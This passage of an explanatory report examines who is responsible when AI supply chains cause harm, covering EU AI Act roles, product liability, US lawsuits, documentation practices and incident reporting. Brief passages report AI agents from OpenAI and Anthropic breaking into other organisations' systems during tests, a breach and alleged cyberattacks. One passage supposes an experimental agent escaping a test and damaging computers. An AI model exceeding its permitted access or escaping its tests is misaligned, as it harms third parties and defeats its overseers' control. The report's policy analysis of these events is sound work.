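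| Contractor to hospital | The labelling instruction | Usually, unless the maker agrees | The contractor may not know the hospital exists |

The law blocks only two of these exchanges. The first is sharing the recordings. Removing the names wouldn't be enough, because a voiceprint is an identifier under HIPAA, so the hospital would have to send written transcripts without identifying details or sign an agreement that covers the recordings. The second is the contractor's warning to the hospital, which the maker could permit by email. A contract may also block the third exchange and part of the fifth, but the parties could change those clauses. The remaining exchanges don't require anyone's permission.

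The hospital could therefore report the two percentages and a few invented conversations. Without seeing a patient's name, the maker could check how its contractor had labelled interpreted speech, ask the workers what they had noticed, correct the labels and warn its other customers. It would have to spend money on a fault that one customer had reported and admit that it had given the instruction.

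The hospital could still have trouble at the first step if the maker asks which version of the model produced the errors. Piernot's *Who is responsible when the AI is wrong?* notes that businesses often don't log this. If the hospital didn't log it and had chosen zero retention, the maker may be unable to reconstruct what happened, even if both are willing to talk.

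## Who is legally answerable when a harm has several makers?

Suppose one of the medicines missing from the hospital's visit summaries was a blood thinner. Another doctor reads the summary and prescribes a drug that is dangerous to take with blood thinners, and the patient has a serious bleed. The patient could seek compensation from the hospital, which relied on the summary; the model maker, which told its contractor to mark other languages as background noise; or the contractor, which followed that instruction.

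In most countries, the patient would ordinarily sue for negligence, and would have to prove that a defendant failed to take reasonable care and that this failure caused the injury. The hospital can argue that it bought a product that a specialist company had tested, the maker that it expected doctors to check the summaries, and the contractor that it did what its customer asked. The patient has seen neither the labelling instruction nor the test results, and may not know that the contractor exists.

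### Proving fault and cause

A defendant is normally at fault only for risks it could have foreseen. Reed and colleagues point out that this limit would remain even if courts treated an AI system as its user's agent or tool, because responsibility for agents and machines isn't absolute. They cite the legal scholar Andrew Selbst, who argues that many AI errors are unforeseeable unless people can see how the system works.

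*Law at the Speed of AI* (Blycha, Myint and colleagues, 2026) takes the opposite view, relying on cases from several countries in which a defendant had to foresee only the kind of harm, not the exact way it would happen. This seems the better argument here, because a company that sells medical summaries can easily foresee that some will leave out a medicine, even if nobody could have predicted which summary would lack a blood thinner.

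Cause is harder to prove. Courts commonly ask whether the defendant's failure more likely than not caused the injury. In the hospital's check, the model left out a medicine in 12% of visits with an interpreter and 4% of other visits. If the labelling instruction explains the whole difference, it caused 8 of every 12 omissions in the interpreted visits, or two thirds, so each of those patients could meet that standard. If the rates had been 7% and 4%, every patient who relied on these figures would lose, even though the instruction would have caused 3 of every 7 omissions, about 43%. As more suppliers contribute to a product's errors, each one's share is more likely to fall below half.

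Contracts can then shift the loss to a different company. Suppliers commonly cap what they owe a customer at about a year's fees. If a court orders an app company to pay a patient €400,000, and the company pays €20,000 a year for its base model, it may recover only €20,000 from the model maker even if the model caused the harm. Customers can also bear the loss, as JPMorgan's clients do when an AI agent causes one, according to ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026).

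Blycha and colleagues cite *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, a 2024 decision in which a Canadian tribunal rejected the airline's argument that its chatbot was responsible for its own statements. A company that uses a chatbot to serve customers therefore can't expect to avoid liability by blaming the software. The decision didn't settle whether the airline could recover the damages from whoever built the chatbot.

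### Roles under the EU's AI Act

The AI Act assigns duties to companies before anyone gets hurt. A "provider" develops an AI system or base model, or has someone else develop it, and puts it on the market under its own name. A "deployer" uses a system in its work. For the transcription app, the model maker is the provider of the base model, the app company is the provider of the finished system, and the clinic is the deployer. The heaviest duties apply to "high-risk" systems, which include hiring software and AI that serves as a safety component in certain products, such as medical devices. An app that only drafts notes might not be high-risk.

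These roles can change. Under Article 25 of the Act, which the European Commission's *Article 25* page summarises, a hospital becomes a provider if it puts its own name on a high-risk system or substantially modifies one. It also becomes one if it gives an ordinary system a high-risk purpose, such as by using the transcription app to decide which emergency patients to treat first.

The original provider then loses that role for the system in question, but has to help its successor. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, which amended the Act in July 2026, specifies that this help includes supplying technical documentation, explaining known limitations and failure modes, and giving access for testing. A company that breaks this duty can be fined, and for large companies the fine can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

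The duty doesn't apply if the original provider has clearly specified that nobody may turn its system into a high-risk one. That is fair to a company that never wanted its product used in an emergency room. But a company can also avoid having to tell the hospital what it knows about the system's failures by adding one sentence to its documentation.

Another part of Article 25 requires the provider of a high-risk system to make a written agreement with whoever supplies its model, tools or components. The agreement must specify the information and technical access the provider needs to comply with the Act. Suppliers of free, open-source components are exempt unless the component is a base model. A company that built hiring software on a downloaded Chinese model would apparently need an agreement with the model's developer. Airbnb and DoorDash had no such agreements for their Chinese models,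 so companies with high-risk products could have to change their practices substantially.

### What a base model's maker must pass on

Article 53 covers base models, whether or not anyone uses them for something high-risk. Steptoe's *EU AI Act Decoded* (2024) explains that the maker must give companies that build on its model enough information to understand what the model can and can't do, and to meet their own duties under the Act. An annex sets the minimum, which includes the tasks the model is for, the permitted uses, the format of inputs and outputs, the type and origin of the training data, and how the maker selected that data.

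This is more than many customers could get through a contract, but it has gaps. The maker can still protect trade secrets. Models under a free and open-source licence are exempt unless the Act classes them as powerful enough to pose a systemic risk. The information goes only to companies that build AI systems, so the app company would receive it but the clinic would not.

Fine-tuning can make the information out of date. The Commission's July 2025 guidelines treat a company that modifies a base model as the provider of a new model only if the change is large, which generally means that it used more than a third of the computing power used to train the original. The app company's fine-tuning would use far less. Orrick's *Downstream Modification of GPAIMs* (2025) notes that neither the Act nor the guidelines settle who must ensure that a smaller modification complies. Possibly nobody has to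 update the documentation, which would then describe a model that behaves differently from the one in the app. If the app were high-risk, the app company would have to document its own system, which would partly fill this gap.

### Duties in force and duties postponed

Most of the rules for high-risk systems were due to apply in August 2026. The European Union postponed them because the technical standards weren't ready and many countries had been slow to set up enforcement authorities.

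| Duty | Applies from |
|---|---|
| Makers of new base models inform the companies that build on them (Article 53) | 2 August 2025 |
| Companies tell people when they are dealing with an AI system | 2 August 2026 |
| Article 53 for base models released before August 2025 | 2 August 2027 |
| Article 25 and other high-risk duties, for uses such as hiring | 2 December 2027 |
| The same duties, for AI in products such as medical devices | 2 August 2028 |

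The duty to explain known failure modes to a company that becomes a high-risk provider is therefore not yet in force. The duty of deployers to monitor high-risk systems and tell the provider about serious incidents is not in force yet either.

A system already on sale when these duties start to apply to its type is exempt from most of them until its design changes significantly, and so are later copies of the same model. Companies therefore do not have to certify old products again, but they have a reason to delay any safety improvement that would count as a significant change. For systems that public authorities use, the exemption ends in August 2030.

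The Commission has been able to enforce the rules on base models since 2 August 2026 (EUbusiness, *EU starts to enforce AI Act rules and transparency requirements*, 2026). Risto Uuk of the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on AI governance, told Jahangir (*Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?*, 2026) that about three weeks later the Commission began asking companies how they comply. The companies reportedly included OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta.

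The Act provides for fines, but these do not pay for the patient's treatment. The fines that the Commission's AI Office imposes go into the EU's budget.

### Product liability for software

The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024), usually called the Product Liability Directive, governs compensation for harm caused by defective products. It replaces a 1985 law and covers products that come onto the market from 9 December 2026, the date by which EU countries must write it into national law. An injured person must prove that a product was defective and that the defect caused the injury, but not that anyone was careless. The directive expressly counts software as a product.

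It also reaches several stages at once. Suppose the bleed happened in an EU country after a clinic used the transcription app.

| Organisation | Liable to the patient under the directive? | Possible defence |
|---|---|---|
| App company | Yes, as the manufacturer | Nobody could have discovered the defect with the knowledge that existed at the time |
| Maker of the base model | Yes, if a defect in the model made the app defective | The app's design or the app company's instructions caused the defect |
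| A company that substantially modifies the app without the app company's consent and sells it | Yes, as a new manufacturer | The defect is in a part that it didn't change |
| Labelling contractor | Unclear, because the data might not count as a component | |
| Clinic | No, if it only uses the app | Ordinary negligence law still applies |

The base model probably counts as a component even if it runs on its maker's computers. The directive's definition includes digital services that a product can't work without, and the app can't write a summary without the model.

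When several companies are liable, the patient can demand the full amount from any of them, which lawyers call joint and several liability. If the award is €400,000 and the app company has only €50,000 left, the patient can collect the rest from the model maker. The companies can then dispute the final split among themselves. A contract may affect that split but cannot reduce what the patient receives. The app company also cannot pay the patient less on the grounds that the clinic should have checked the summary.

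A special rule lets a manufacturer agree in advance not to claim money back from a small software supplier, which may help a start-up that couldn't otherwise afford to sell to a large company. The patient can still sue the start-up directly.

### Modified models and missing evidence

A manufacturer can usually defend itself by proving that the defect probably appeared after the product went on sale. It loses this defence if the defect comes from software, a missing safety update or a substantial modification that was still within its control. Control includes changes the manufacturer authorised or agreed to. A model maker that fine-tunes a model for a customer on its own machines has clearly agreed to the change, so it would find it hard to deny responsibility for the result. It is less clear what happens when someone downloads a model and retrains it, because an open licence also permits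 changes.

A company that fine-tunes a model may struggle to defend itself because it can rarely point to a part of the model that it left unchanged. Someone who replaces a car's brakes, by contrast, can prove that the fault was in the steering.

The directive also makes it easier for patients to prove their case. Once a patient has made a plausible case, a court can order the defendant to disclose relevant material, with protection for trade secrets. If the defendant doesn't disclose it, the court presumes that the product was defective. It also presumes a defect if the product didn't meet a mandatory safety requirement meant to prevent that kind of injury, or if it obviously malfunctioned. If technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, the patient need only show that a defect, or its link to the injury, is likely. The defendant can try to disprove any of these presumptions.

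Until the AI Act's postponed high-risk duties apply, a patient can't use a breach of them to establish a defect.

A court can order disclosure only of evidence the defendant has, so a model maker that never compared its error rates for interpreted and other visits has no comparison to disclose. But the maker can't use its ignorance as a defence, because the defence for undiscoverable defects depends on what science could have revealed, not on what the company knew. EU countries may remove that defence for some products. A company that tests its product and keeps records is also better able to disprove a presumption.

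### Harms outside the directive

The directive covers death, injury, medically recognised psychological harm, and damage to private property or data. It doesn't cover purely financial loss, as ActuIA points out, so a client whose AI agent makes a bad trade can't claim under it. An applicant whom hiring software rejected because of her sex can't either, although she may have a claim under discrimination law.

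Businesses can't claim for their own losses. Free software developed non-commercially is exempt, but a company that builds it into a product it sells is liable for the result. The old law still applies to products already on the market.

A manufacturer may also avoid liability for harm from a model that is still being tested. It isn't liable if it proves that it never put the product on the market or into service. If an experimental AI agent broke out of a test and damaged somebody's computers, its maker could try to use this defence.

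### The withdrawn AI liability proposal

In September 2022 the Commission proposed a second law, the AI Liability Directive, for cases where national law requires proof of fault. It would have let courts order companies to disclose evidence about high-risk systems. In some cases, courts would also have presumed that a defendant's fault had caused what the AI did. Someone claiming discrimination, for example, could have used these rules without having suffered a physical injury.

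The Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal, saying it foresaw no agreement. Opponents had argued that the AI Act and the new product rules already covered enough. Jahangir reports that Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner in charge of technology, still maintains that the AI Act is adequate for the risks of autonomous agents.

The proposal has regained support since reports that AI agents from OpenAI and Anthropic got into other organisations' systems during tests. Brando Benifei, a social democrat, Kim van Sparrentak, a Green, and Axel Voss, a conservative, are among the members of the European Parliament who have spoken publicly about gaps in the law. Stanciuc (2026), in *Von der Leyen’s centrist allies clash over AI liability rules*, quotes a Green member as saying, "If a phone charger explodes in your house, we never call it innovative." The article also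 reports that lawmakers are split, and the three members don't have a united majority behind them.

The new directive already treats software like other products, which the comparison is a good argument for doing. A better argument for a separate law is that the directive leaves out financial loss, discrimination, harm to businesses and possibly accidents during testing. A revived proposal would need to deal with at least some of these to be worthwhile. The 2022 version would have made fault easier to prove, but it would not have made companies liable for accidents they had taken reasonable care to prevent.

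### American lawsuits that reach across the stages

The US has no equivalent of the AI Act or the directive, so judges apply older law case by case. Three lawsuits test whether that law can apply to a company that didn't deal directly with the person harmed, or that hadn't yet supplied its model to anyone.

Megan Garcia sued Character Technologies and Google in a federal court in Florida in 2024. Her 14-year-old son had died by suicide after months of conversations with chatbots on Character.AI, Character Technologies' app. Garcia argued that Google was liable as the maker of a component because it had helped to build its language model technology into the app. In May 2025 the judge refused to dismiss most of the case, including that claim. The ruling meant only that her allegations, if true, could support the claims. In January 2026 the parties told the court that they had agreed to settle,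 so no court decided whether Google was a component maker or whether the app was defective.

The claim relied on a common American rule about components. A supplier is liable if the component was defective, or if the supplier took a substantial part in building it into a product and this made the product defective. The second condition could discourage model makers from working closely with deployers. A model maker that spends a month helping a customer adapt its model may take on liability that it would have avoided by only giving the customer access.

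In *Mobley v. Workday*, Derek Mobley is suing the company that makes the screening software instead of the employers who use it. Mobley, who is Black and over 40 and has anxiety and depression, applied for more than 100 jobs through Workday's system and got none. American discrimination law mainly binds employers, but in July 2024 a federal judge in California let the claim that Workday had acted as the employers' agent go forward, as Blycha and colleagues note. Mobley alleges that employers delegated part of their hiring to the software, which rejected some applicants and recommended others.

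In May 2025 the judge provisionally allowed other applicants aged 40 and over to join the age discrimination claim. Neither decision found that Workday had discriminated. If the agency argument succeeds at trial, software companies whose products make hiring decisions will find it harder to refer complaints to the employer. The argument might not apply to a supplier further upstream, such as the maker of a base model inside the screening software, because employers don't delegate anything directly to that company.

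California filed the newest of the three cases, *People of the State of California v. OpenAI Foundation*, on 16 November 2026. According to Blycha and colleagues, the state alleges that OpenAI endangered the public by knowingly developing and testing highly capable models without adequate safeguards and monitoring, and that it made misleading public statements about safety. The complaint follows several alleged cyberattacks involving OpenAI's agents, including one on Hugging Face in July. The court has not ruled on the allegations. Because the case concerns OpenAI's own development and testing, the company can't easily blame a deployer.

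### Washington's turn to liability

In autumn 2026, the Trump administration began presenting lawsuits as an alternative to new safety rules. *If AI is going to destroy humanity* (Pringle, 2026) reports that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told AI companies in September, "We cannot absolve you of responsibility." *Trump's AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue* (Eastland, 2026) reports that Bessent and David Sacks, the former White House adviser on AI, want developers to be financially responsible for their products' safety and think existing liability law would work better than new rules. President Trump added that the Justice Department should step in if models get out of hand.

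On 9 October the administration's new AI task force, the Super Intelligence Force, warned companies that they must disclose incidents immediately and repair any harm. It had just learned of a breach by Anthropic. It threatened unspecified consequences for delay.

Lawyers whom Eastland interviewed doubt that existing law is strong enough. Few precedents establish who pays for damage by an AI agent or how careful its developer has to be, and both the developer and the user shape what the agent does. *When AI Agents Act, Who Answers?* (Rossini, 2026) also finds essential gaps in liability for AI agents, especially for model developers. Relying on lawsuits instead of rules is therefore risky. A company can't plan around a standard of care that courts may take years to set, and nobody can sue until after the damage.

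Several members of Congress want to change the law. Senators from both parties called for makers and users of advanced models to face civil and criminal liability, according to Law360's *Senate Panel Seeks To Hold AI Giants Liable For Rogue Hacks*. Law360's *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms* reports that a House Democrat then published a draft bill to make it easier for injured people to sue developers. The senior Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee released a separate plan for catastrophic risks on the same day.

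The AI LEAD Act, an earlier bill that Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley introduced in September 2025, divides the responsibility more precisely. It would treat AI systems as products and let people sue developers over defective designs and missing warnings. A deployer would be liable like a developer if it substantially modified the system or deliberately misused it. This resembles the European approach. Bills that Congress hasn't passed when its current term ends on 3 January 2027 will lapse, and their sponsors would have to reintroduce them.

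### Whether liability rewards knowing or not knowing

The choice of who pays also affects who looks for faults. Suppose a company can test a model for a fault at a cost of €200,000. There is a 10% chance that the model has the fault, which would cause €10 million of harm unless the company repaired it for €1 million. On average, testing and any necessary repair cost €300,000 and prevent €1 million of harm, so the company ought to test.

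| What the company has to pay for | Average cost if it doesn't test | Average cost if it tests | Cheaper choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| All the harm, whatever it knew | €1,000,000 | €300,000 | Test |
| Only harm from faults it knew about | €0 | €300,000 | Don't test |
| Harm from faults it should have known about, if victims can prove this for a fifth of the harm | €200,000 | €300,000 | Don't test |
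| A quarter of the harm, with three other firms paying the rest | €250,000 | €300,000 | Don't test |

The numbers are invented and leave out reputation and conscience, which also lead companies to test. But they illustrate how making a company pay only for faults it knew about, which seems fair, lets it save money by not looking for them. A duty to find faults helps only if victims can prove a breach often enough, which in this example means for more than 30% of the harm. Splitting the bill equally among four firms has the same weakness as dividing the revenue in the economic models of safety spending.

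Joint liability reduces the last problem. If the other three firms could go bankrupt, the fourth may have to pay for all of the harm, which brings its situation closer to the one in the first row. Large model makers are the most likely to be that fourth firm.

### Liability for the maker, the deployer or both

Bessent and Sacks would put the main burden on the model maker. A maker can correct a fault once for all its customers and usually has the money to compensate people. If it has to pay regardless of what it knew about the fault, it also has a strong reason to test. But it would then also pay for harm caused by careless customers, and might refuse to sell to hospitals as a result. A hospital that never pays would have less reason to count the errors in its summaries, and the maker depends on those counts.

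Holding the deployer liable is simpler for the patient, who knows which hospital provided the treatment. It also gives the hospital a reason to check how well the product works for its own patients, which it can do by comparing summaries with recordings. The hospital chose the product, but it can't inspect the training data or correct the model. Rules that apply only to deployers may also backfire by leading the maker to spend less on safety.

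Blycha and colleagues add that companies may avoid AI agents altogether if they are strictly liable for them and have no practical way to manage or insure the risk. They propose a registry of AI agents to solve this, so they have an interest in making the problem look serious. Still, a small clinic could well be unable to afford insurance against that liability.

Reed and colleagues prefer to divide responsibility among the parties involved. The organisation that uses the AI would remain primarily responsible to its regulator, but the developers and firms in between would also answer for risks according to their contribution, knowledge, control and ability to prevent harm. They argue that holding one party responsible for everything makes it liable for things it can neither know nor control. Their proposal concerns regulation, but the same reasoning applies to compensation.

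Dividing liability by each firm's contribution and knowledge has two difficulties. Courts would need to work out how much each firm contributed to a model whose ingredients nobody can separate, and an injured patient shouldn't have to wait while they try. Also, if a firm's share of liability rises with its knowledge, the firm benefits from knowing less, unless "knowledge" includes whatever it could reasonably have found out.

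A combination would work better than any of the three alone. The patient could collect the full amount from any firm whose product was defective, and the firms would then divide the cost according to what each controlled and could have discovered. The new directive already gives patients this right for physical injuries, but it leaves the division of the cost mostly to national law and to the firms' own contracts, where a large supplier can usually get the terms it wants.

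Reporting a fault can expose a company to legal risk. In November the Super Intelligence Force urged American agencies to limit the regulatory liability of companies that report critical incidents, according to *White House Eases AI Liability to Boost Incident Reporting*, a news page from the software company Emergent. Combined with October's threat to punish delay, this would make reporting an incident less risky with regulators than staying silent. But it might not protect a company from lawsuits by victims, whose lawyers could try to use the report as evidence that the company knew about the fault.

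## Which ways of rejoining the stages work, and how well?

The simplest remedy would be to let the last company in the chain fix any problems it inherits. If fine-tuning could undo any earlier choice, the company behind a transcription app wouldn't need to know how the maker trained the base model. Hopkins and colleagues tested something close to this in their experiment with bird photographs, and found that a customer can undo a maker's choice and still end up worse off.

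### What fine-tuning can repair

Water birds against water made up 40% of the photographs, and the other three combinations of bird and background made up 20% each. Two thirds of the birds against water were therefore water birds, so a model could gain some accuracy by using the background, which a fair model would ignore.

The base models learned from about 60% of the photographs, and the "customer" fine-tuned them on another 20%. At both stages, training minimised the same kind of sum:

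error + α × unfairness

The number α sets how much fairness counts. The researchers tried values of α from 0 to 25.6 and three definitions of unfairness. Unfairness meant a difference between the two backgrounds in how often the model answers "water bird", in the rate of one kind of mistake, or in the rates of both kinds. The researchers repeated the base training 20 times from different random starts.

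For each base model, they then looked for the most accurate fine-tuned model at each level of fairness. These results form a curve called a Pareto frontier. The curve got worse as the maker's α rose, so customers could not fully repair the base models. It also depended more on the maker's definition of fairness than on the customer's. Customers who used the same definition as the maker had no consistent advantage, so choosing a supplier with similar goals may not help.

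Hopkins and colleagues also give a mathematical reason. A base model computes a set of features from each input and adds them up using weights. The customer keeps the features and chooses new weights, *r*. Let *e*₀ measure how much the base model's answers depend on an attribute its maker wanted it to ignore, and *e*₁ how much the fine-tuned model's answers depend on the same attribute. Let *h* measure how much the fine-tuned model's answers depend on another attribute, which the customer wants it to ignore. Then

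*A* × *e*₁/*e*₀ ≤ ‖*r*‖ ≤ *B* × *h*

where ‖*r*‖ is the overall size of the new weights. A customer that relaxes the maker's restriction raises *e*₁ and so needs larger weights, but larger weights require a larger *h*, which means giving up some of the customer's own goal. Suppose *A* is 1 and *B* is 50. Raising *e*₁ to five times *e*₀ then requires an *h* of at least 0.1, and raising it to ten times *e*₀ requires at least 0.2. In reality *A* and *B* depend on the models, so the formula can't predict how much a particular customer will lose.

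The experiment used one collection of photographs and one type of small model. The maker's and customer's photographs also came from the same source, so the result could differ for a hospital whose patients are unlike those in the maker's data. Hopkins and colleagues don't regard any of this as an argument against fairness requirements. They expect any upstream choice, including ignoring fairness, to have similar effects.

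Some repairs therefore have to happen upstream. The customer needs to know what the maker did, or have a way to get it changed.

### Datasheets and model cards

The most common way to pass on context is to write it down. A datasheet is a set of answers to standard questions about a dataset, such as who collected it, how they labelled it and which uses to avoid. A model card similarly records a model's purpose, test results and limits.

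Both are easiest to write while the work is going on. Winecoff and Bogen (2024) point out in *Improving governance outcomes through AI documentation* that nobody can work out how labellers made their decisions by inspecting the finished system, and that this information may be very difficult to reconstruct later.

Some evidence suggests that datasheets help people notice ethical problems in a dataset. In a 2021 experiment cited in *Right the docs* (2023), Karen Boyd gave 23 people a dataset with deliberate ethical problems and asked them to think aloud while they used it. The 11 who had a datasheet mentioned the problems earlier and more often. The experiment was small and did not measure whether people with datasheets built less harmful models.

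Most proposals for documentation have less support than that. Winecoff and Bogen reviewed 37 of them, and only eight included evidence about their use. They found another 14 studies elsewhere. The main obstacles to documentation were a lack of time and reward, poor communication between departments, limited power to act on ethical concerns, and forms that didn't fit into people's daily work.

### How completely people fill them in

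*The State of Documentation Practices of Third-party Machine Learning Models and Datasets* (2023) found that in July 2022, 40% of the 55,280 models on Hugging Face and 28% of its 6,758 datasets had a non-empty card. Less than three years later, *We Should Chart an Atlas of All the World's Models* (2025) reported that more than 60% of the site's models had no card. The share of models with a card had hardly changed, though the site had grown much larger.

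Many of those models are experiments that few people use. Cards are much more common among popular models. In *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models*, Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026) found that 498 of the 500 most downloaded models in January 2026 had a card.

A model card may contain little information. In *A Large-Scale Measurement of AI Bill of Materials Completeness*, Erfan, Ryan and Rahman (2026) examined 97,940 models with more than 100 downloads each. They used software to turn each model's page into a bill of materials, a machine-readable list of what went into a product.

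| Information the software found | Share of models |
|---|---|
| Licence | 73% |
| Names of training datasets | 39% |
| Training settings | 25% |
| Technical limitations | 17% |
| Safety risks | 10% |
| A description with real content | 0.2% |

These figures are probably too low. The software didn't find a statement of intended use for any model, yet *Learning From the Best* (2026) found sections on intended use, limitations, risks or misuse in 12 of 18 popular model cards. But the software's errors alone can't easily explain some of the large differences between models. Limitations appeared in 49% of bills of materials for models whose pages linked to a research paper and named their datasets, compared with 7% for models whose pages did neither.

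Developers are best at documenting what other engineers want to know. In a sample of 100 model cards, *AI Transparency Atlas* (2025) found that more than 90% described the model's design and test results, but more than 80% had nothing on how to interpret its answers. *Model Hubs and Beyond* (2025) found that 91% of the models it examined lacked complete information about their uses.

Safety sections are often vague. Chae and colleagues found some safety content for 75% of the 500 popular models, but much of it was general warnings, such as that a model "may generate harmful content". A clinic can't do much with a warning that applies to every language model. It needs to know what the maker tested, which failures the maker saw and under what conditions.

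Chae and colleagues also found that developers rarely disclose in any standard way which other models influenced theirs, for example by producing some of its training data. A customer comparing two models may not know that both learned from the same one. The more popular of the 500 models weren't documented more fully. Documentation depended much more on the developer's habits. For example, Meta and Google wrote more about safety than Alibaba's Qwen team did.

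Even the most open developers leave out a lot about their data. None of the sixteen notable open releases in Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) included the full account of training data that the Open Source Initiative's definition of open-source AI requires.

### Transparency scores for large model makers

The Foundation Model Transparency Index scores large companies on 100 kinds of information about their main models. The latest edition, *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, December 2025), scored 13 companies.

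| Companies | Average score out of 100 |
|---|---|
| IBM, Writer, AI21 Labs | 78 |
| Anthropic, Google, Amazon, OpenAI, DeepSeek, Meta, Alibaba | 36 |
| Mistral, Midjourney, xAI | 15 |

The overall average was 41, down from 58 in 2024 and close to the 2023 average of 37. Part of the drop came from new and stricter criteria, so it may overstate how much more secretive companies became. But some companies did stop disclosing information. In 2024, AI21 Labs published the computing power and energy it used for training, but in 2025 it did not.

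Companies disclosed least about the start of the chain (training data and computing power) and the end (use and impact). None adequately disclosed how much its training data overlapped with the tests it reported. Deployers need this information because a model can score well on a test just because the questions were in its training data.

Companies that sell mainly to other businesses were more open. According to Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), these four companies earned about five times as many points as the rest for information on data and other inputs. Business customers may have asked for this information, or the companies may be using openness to attract them, but four companies are too few to tell.

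### Does disclosure become box-filling?

Critics of disclosure worry that companies will fill in forms without learning or revealing anything. In the study of 97,940 models, for example, nearly every bill of materials had something in the description field, but only 211 had an informative description. Some of the engineers Widder and Nafus interviewed worked in teams that gave ethics paperwork to contractors, which suggests the teams didn't expect to learn from it. *Model Hubs and Beyond* also reports that well-documented models didn't reliably perform well.

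The best reply is that asking companies for information can reveal new facts. When the index's researchers first asked companies to submit reports in 2024, the companies disclosed previously unpublished information on an average of 16.6 of the 100 indicators. Several revealed for the first time how much computing power they had used. But this depends on companies' goodwill. Of those the researchers contacted, 74% agreed to submit reports in 2024 and only 30% in 2025.

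Both sides have a point, and how useful a form is depends largely on its questions. A company can answer "Does the model have limitations?" with a standard paragraph, but to answer "How often does it leave out a medicine in visits with an interpreter?" it has to count, and a customer can check the result. A short form with questions like the second would be more useful than a long one that a company can complete from its marketing material. Chae and colleagues propose a similar "safety card", covering a model's ancestry, its safety training and its behaviour in safety tests. It is still a proposal, so it can't yet settle the argument.

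### Mixed teams

Written forms contain only what their authors thought to include. If a nurse or a labeller is on the team, an engineer can ask them about something that nobody expected to matter.

Nahar and colleagues, who interviewed practitioners at 28 organisations, recommend more support for teams that combine different kinds of expertise. But one of their examples shows that a team can have mixed technical skills and still not include the people who use the product. A single team of eight was building a health product for a government client. It included software engineers and only one data scientist, who felt somewhat isolated. The client was distant, and the team got feedback only when something went wrong.

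Two medical projects suggest that people who know the setting can contribute a lot. Structured forms improved doctors' diagnoses of abdominal pain even without a computer, and outside researchers helped the maker of the care-programme algorithm find a label less biased than cost. Neither project compared a mixed team with a divided one. A fair test would give the same problem to several teams of each kind.

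Mixed teams take time and money. A doctor who spends one day a week on a project costs the hospital a fifth of a salary, and the North Carolina intake form took 19 months of weekly meetings. This may be worthwhile for a specialised medical product, but the maker of a general base model couldn't include someone from every field that uses it.

Inviting data workers to meetings may also achieve little if they fear losing pay or work for disagreeing. A better approach may be to let labellers mark items as doubtful, pay them the full rate for those items, and keep the marks in the dataset. Engineers could also label a few hundred items themselves before writing the instructions. In Ali and colleagues' experiment, models trained on every rating became less toxic than those trained on a majority vote.

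### One owner for every stage

A company that owned the data, the model and the product could fix a fault at any stage without asking another company's permission. It would also have more reason to invest in safety, because it would keep the full return.

But common ownership doesn't guarantee that people talk to each other. Many of the gaps that Nahar and colleagues found were between departments of the same organisation. Epic sold hospitals both record software and a sepsis model, but the model's first version still relied on billing codes that hospitals used in different ways.

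A single owner also has more power over its customers. Hopkins, Klyman and colleagues note that a few companies already control most of the computing power and funding, and that a model maker can make it hard for customers to leave by bundling its model with development tools and other services. A hospital that depends on one company for its records, its model and its computers is in a weak position to complain. It also loses the protection of suppliers checking each other, since a company that trains on another company's labels has a commercial reason to look for bad ones.

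Hopkins, Klyman and colleagues compare a health-care chain under a single owner with two other types of market. These are simplified examples, so they can't show how often single owners do better in practice. A single owner seems most promising where the product is narrow and the same people can follow it from the data to the patient. For general-purpose models, single ownership would concentrate much power and might not improve communication.

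### The right to test and to know about changes

Customers that can't join the maker's team can try to get rights by contract. The most useful are probably the rights to test the model, share the results, and be told before the model changes.

Testing has a good record. In the care-programme, sepsis and toy bear cases, outsiders found the fault by examining the system with real patients' records or in conditions close to real use, not by reading a model card. For a model that runs on its maker's computers, testers may need only a test account and enough credit for a few thousand requests. Wan and colleagues include such credits in their index, along with a "safe harbor" policy that explains whether the company will take legal action against people who test its models in good faith.

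The case for giving notice of model changes is just as practical. In 2023 Lingjiao Chen, Matei Zaharia and James Zou gave OpenAI's GPT-4 the same questions in March and June. Its accuracy at telling whether a number was prime fell from 84% to 51%, though it did better on some other tasks. The newer version may have responded differently to the wording rather than lost ability, but a product that relied on the old behaviour would have failed in either case.

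A good notice clause would require the maker to identify the exact version, give the customer a set period of warning, and keep the old version running long enough for the customer to compare the two on its own cases. Some makers already offer dated versions and announce when they will retire them. Running two versions costs money. A long notice period could also delay an urgent safety repair, so the clause would need an exception for emergencies. It would also have to apply at every step, because a clinic that buys an app gains little if the model maker warns the app company but the app company doesn't warn the clinic.

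A customer that runs its own copy of an open-weight model doesn't need notice of changes, because the copy changes only when the customer changes it. But it is harder to get a fault repaired, because, as Chae and colleagues point out, makers of open-weight models often have no practical way to detect or correct problems in products built on them.

American hospitals already buy many supplies through purchasing groups, and such a group could demand these clauses for members too small to negotiate their own. It would be hard to measure how much harm the clauses prevent, because when a customer catches a bad update before using it, nobody can count the injuries the update would have caused.

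### Shared reports of flaws and incidents

Pooled reports can reveal faults that no single customer could detect. Suppose 50 clinics each use the same transcription app for 200 visits a month, and an update raises the rate of serious errors from 1% to 1.5%.

| | Visits a month | Expected errors before | Expected errors after |
|---|---|---|---|
| One clinic | 200 | 2 | 3 |
| All 50 clinics | 10,000 | 100 | 150 |

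One clinic would notice nothing unusual, because its error count often varies by one or two from month to month. Across all the clinics, random variation is typically about 10 errors, so an increase of 50 is very unlikely to be chance.

The clinics would have to report the number of visits, the errors and the version of the app they used. Collections of news stories about AI accidents show what can go wrong, but they don't include the number of times nothing went wrong, so nobody can calculate a rate from them.

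Aviation has a well-known shared channel: a confidential system, run by NASA since 1976, through which pilots, air traffic controllers and others report safety problems. NASA removes identifying details and shares what it learns, and people who report their own unintentional violations can usually avoid a penalty. Flying has become much safer since then, but aircraft and training have also improved, so it's hard to say how much the reports contributed.

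AI companies have some channels of their own. Wan and colleagues check whether each company has a process for outsiders to report flaws, a way to submit feedback, a published summary of that feedback, and a bug bounty, which rewards people for reporting faults. OpenAI disclosed enough about its bounty to earn the point in 2025, but Anthropic did not. Bounties often concentrate on security holes, so a report of a missing medicine might not qualify.

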